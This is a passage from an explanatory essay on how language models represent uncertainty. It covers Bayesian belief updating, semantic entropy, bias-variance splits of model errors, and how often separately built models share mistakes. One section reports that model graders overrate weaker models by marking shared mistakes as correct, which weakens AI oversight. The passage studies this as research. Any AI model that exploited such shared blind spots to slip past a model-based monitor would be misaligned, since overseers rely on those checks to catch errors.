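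Given 50 coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more but failed more often when they generated 100. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on numbers from a Gaussian distribution. Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly uncertainty about the coin fell as the prompt included more flips. Uncertainty fell more slowly than Bayes' rule requires in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, and at closer to the right rate in Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3. These models are now several generations old, and long sequences are a severe test because a 1% chance of going wrong at each step would give a 63% chance of at least one failure in 100 steps.

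In a later test with ordinary questions, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026, *From Drift to Coherence*) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in one sequence, with its earlier answers kept in the context. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the sequence with five separately sampled answers removed most of the drift. Stable averages are necessary but not sufficient for coherent updating.

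Belief updating seems to improve with scale. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable pretrained models revised their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' theorem. But *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that updating got worse over long interactions, both in the models' internal beliefs and in the beliefs they stated. In early rounds, the internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the stated ones.

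*Martingale Score* (2025) measures whether a model's starting belief predicts the direction in which it will revise that belief. A model would fail this test if it became more confident whenever it started above 50%, regardless of the evidence. But a model that never changed its mind would pass, so this test needs to be combined with one like the hints test.

### Answers that change from sample to sample

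The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave suggest an easy way to measure ignorance, which is to ask the same question repeatedly and see how much the answers vary. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures this variation by grouping the answers by meaning and computing the entropy of the groups. If eight of ten answers mean Paris and two mean Rome, the semantic entropy is 0.50 nats, however the answers are worded.

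When a question has one right answer, the true entropy is zero, so a calibrated model's semantic entropy is a reasonable measure of missing knowledge. In general, though, semantic entropy measures total uncertainty. It can be high when a model is asked to name any European capital, even if the model knows them all, and it is zero for a model that always repeats the same mistake.

Semantic entropy also depends on the sampling temperature, which users can change. If the Paris and Rome answers are single tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20%, halving the temperature changes these to 94% and 6%. The entropy falls from 0.50 to 0.22 nats, although the network's weights and knowledge are the same. All the samples come from one predictive distribution, so their variation doesn't show how uncertain that distribution is.

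Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used repeated samples for a different purpose, to find out whether models fail consistently or erratically. They ran each model at least 30 times per question and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

The bias term is the error of the model's average answer, and the variance is how far individual answers scatter around that average. Their main measure is the share of the error that comes from variance. On multiple-choice questions, they compute the variance with the same formula as the geometric spread in ensembles. They compare repeated runs of one network rather than the separately trained networks of an ensemble, varying the random draws and the worked examples in the prompt.

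In tests of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science, general knowledge, programming and safety questions, variance made up a larger share of the error when a question required more reasoning. Some of this reflects the difficulty of the questions, but the pattern also held within single questions, where answers with longer-than-usual reasoning varied more than those with shorter reasoning, with little difference in accuracy.

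As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, the variance share fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend there was noisy. This share can rise even when answers become less erratic. For example, if a larger model cuts the bias term from 0.30 to 0.10 and the variance from 0.30 to 0.15, both kinds of error fall, but the variance share rises from 50% to 60%.

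Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. In the example, averaging four answers would cut the variance from 0.15 to 0.04 but leave the 0.10 from bias. Repeated sampling therefore can't reveal or remove a model's consistent errors, which are the ones that most resemble a confident false belief.

### Different models, same mistakes

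Separately built models often make the same mistakes, whereas different answers to the same question would suggest that their training did not settle the answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected from random choice |
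|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. Even after accounting for these factors, more accurate models shared more of their mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached the same conclusion with a measure that also uses the models' probabilities.

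Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If independent test-takers, when wrong, chose the same one of three wrong options 70% of the time and each of the others 15%, they would agree on 54% of their joint mistakes. The 60% agreement on HELM could therefore come largely from the questions rather than from similar training. In either case, the agreement isn't evidence that the answer is right.

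Agreement between models should raise confidence less the more often they fail together. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-choice questions. If their mistakes were independent and random, an answer they agreed on would be right 98% of the time. Now suppose that both are wrong on 15% of questions and choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. An answer they agreed on would then be right only 89% of the time, so the risk of error would be about five times as high.

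The same problem arises when one model grades another. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that such graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. Shared mistakes also limit the larger-model test of Ahdritz and colleagues. If both models confidently make the same mistake, the test doesn't count it as missing knowledge.

### Where the comparison with a sharp believer holds

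Base models come closest to having precise beliefs when text has many good continuations. Their probabilities for such text are calibrated, and a hint about one writer's choice of words changes their predictions less than it does for other text. This is appropriate, because the wording of one document is weak evidence about the wording of the next.

Base models can be just as well calibrated on facts they haven't learned, but at least some of them change these predictions easily, so they don't treat the probabilities as known chances. Either a precise but weakly held belief or an imprecise belief would explain this behavior.

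Post-trained models that answer directly often look sharper because they repeat one answer and rarely abstain. Rewarding correct answers is enough to produce both behaviors. The published repetition tests used LLaMA and Pythia base models, so they don't show whether post-training also makes answers harder to change. Reasoning models behave most like ideal Bayesians when a problem supplies its own probabilities. Their beliefs in those problems are precise, but the models revise them as evidence arrives, which a strictly sharp believer would not do.

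It is harder to tell whether any of these models has imprecise beliefs, because nearly all these tests elicit or calculate a single probability. The betting test, in which a model can refuse both sides of a bet, would be more informative, but its rules would have to make refusal worthwhile, because a model trained on ordinary benchmarks has learned that abstaining never earns a point.
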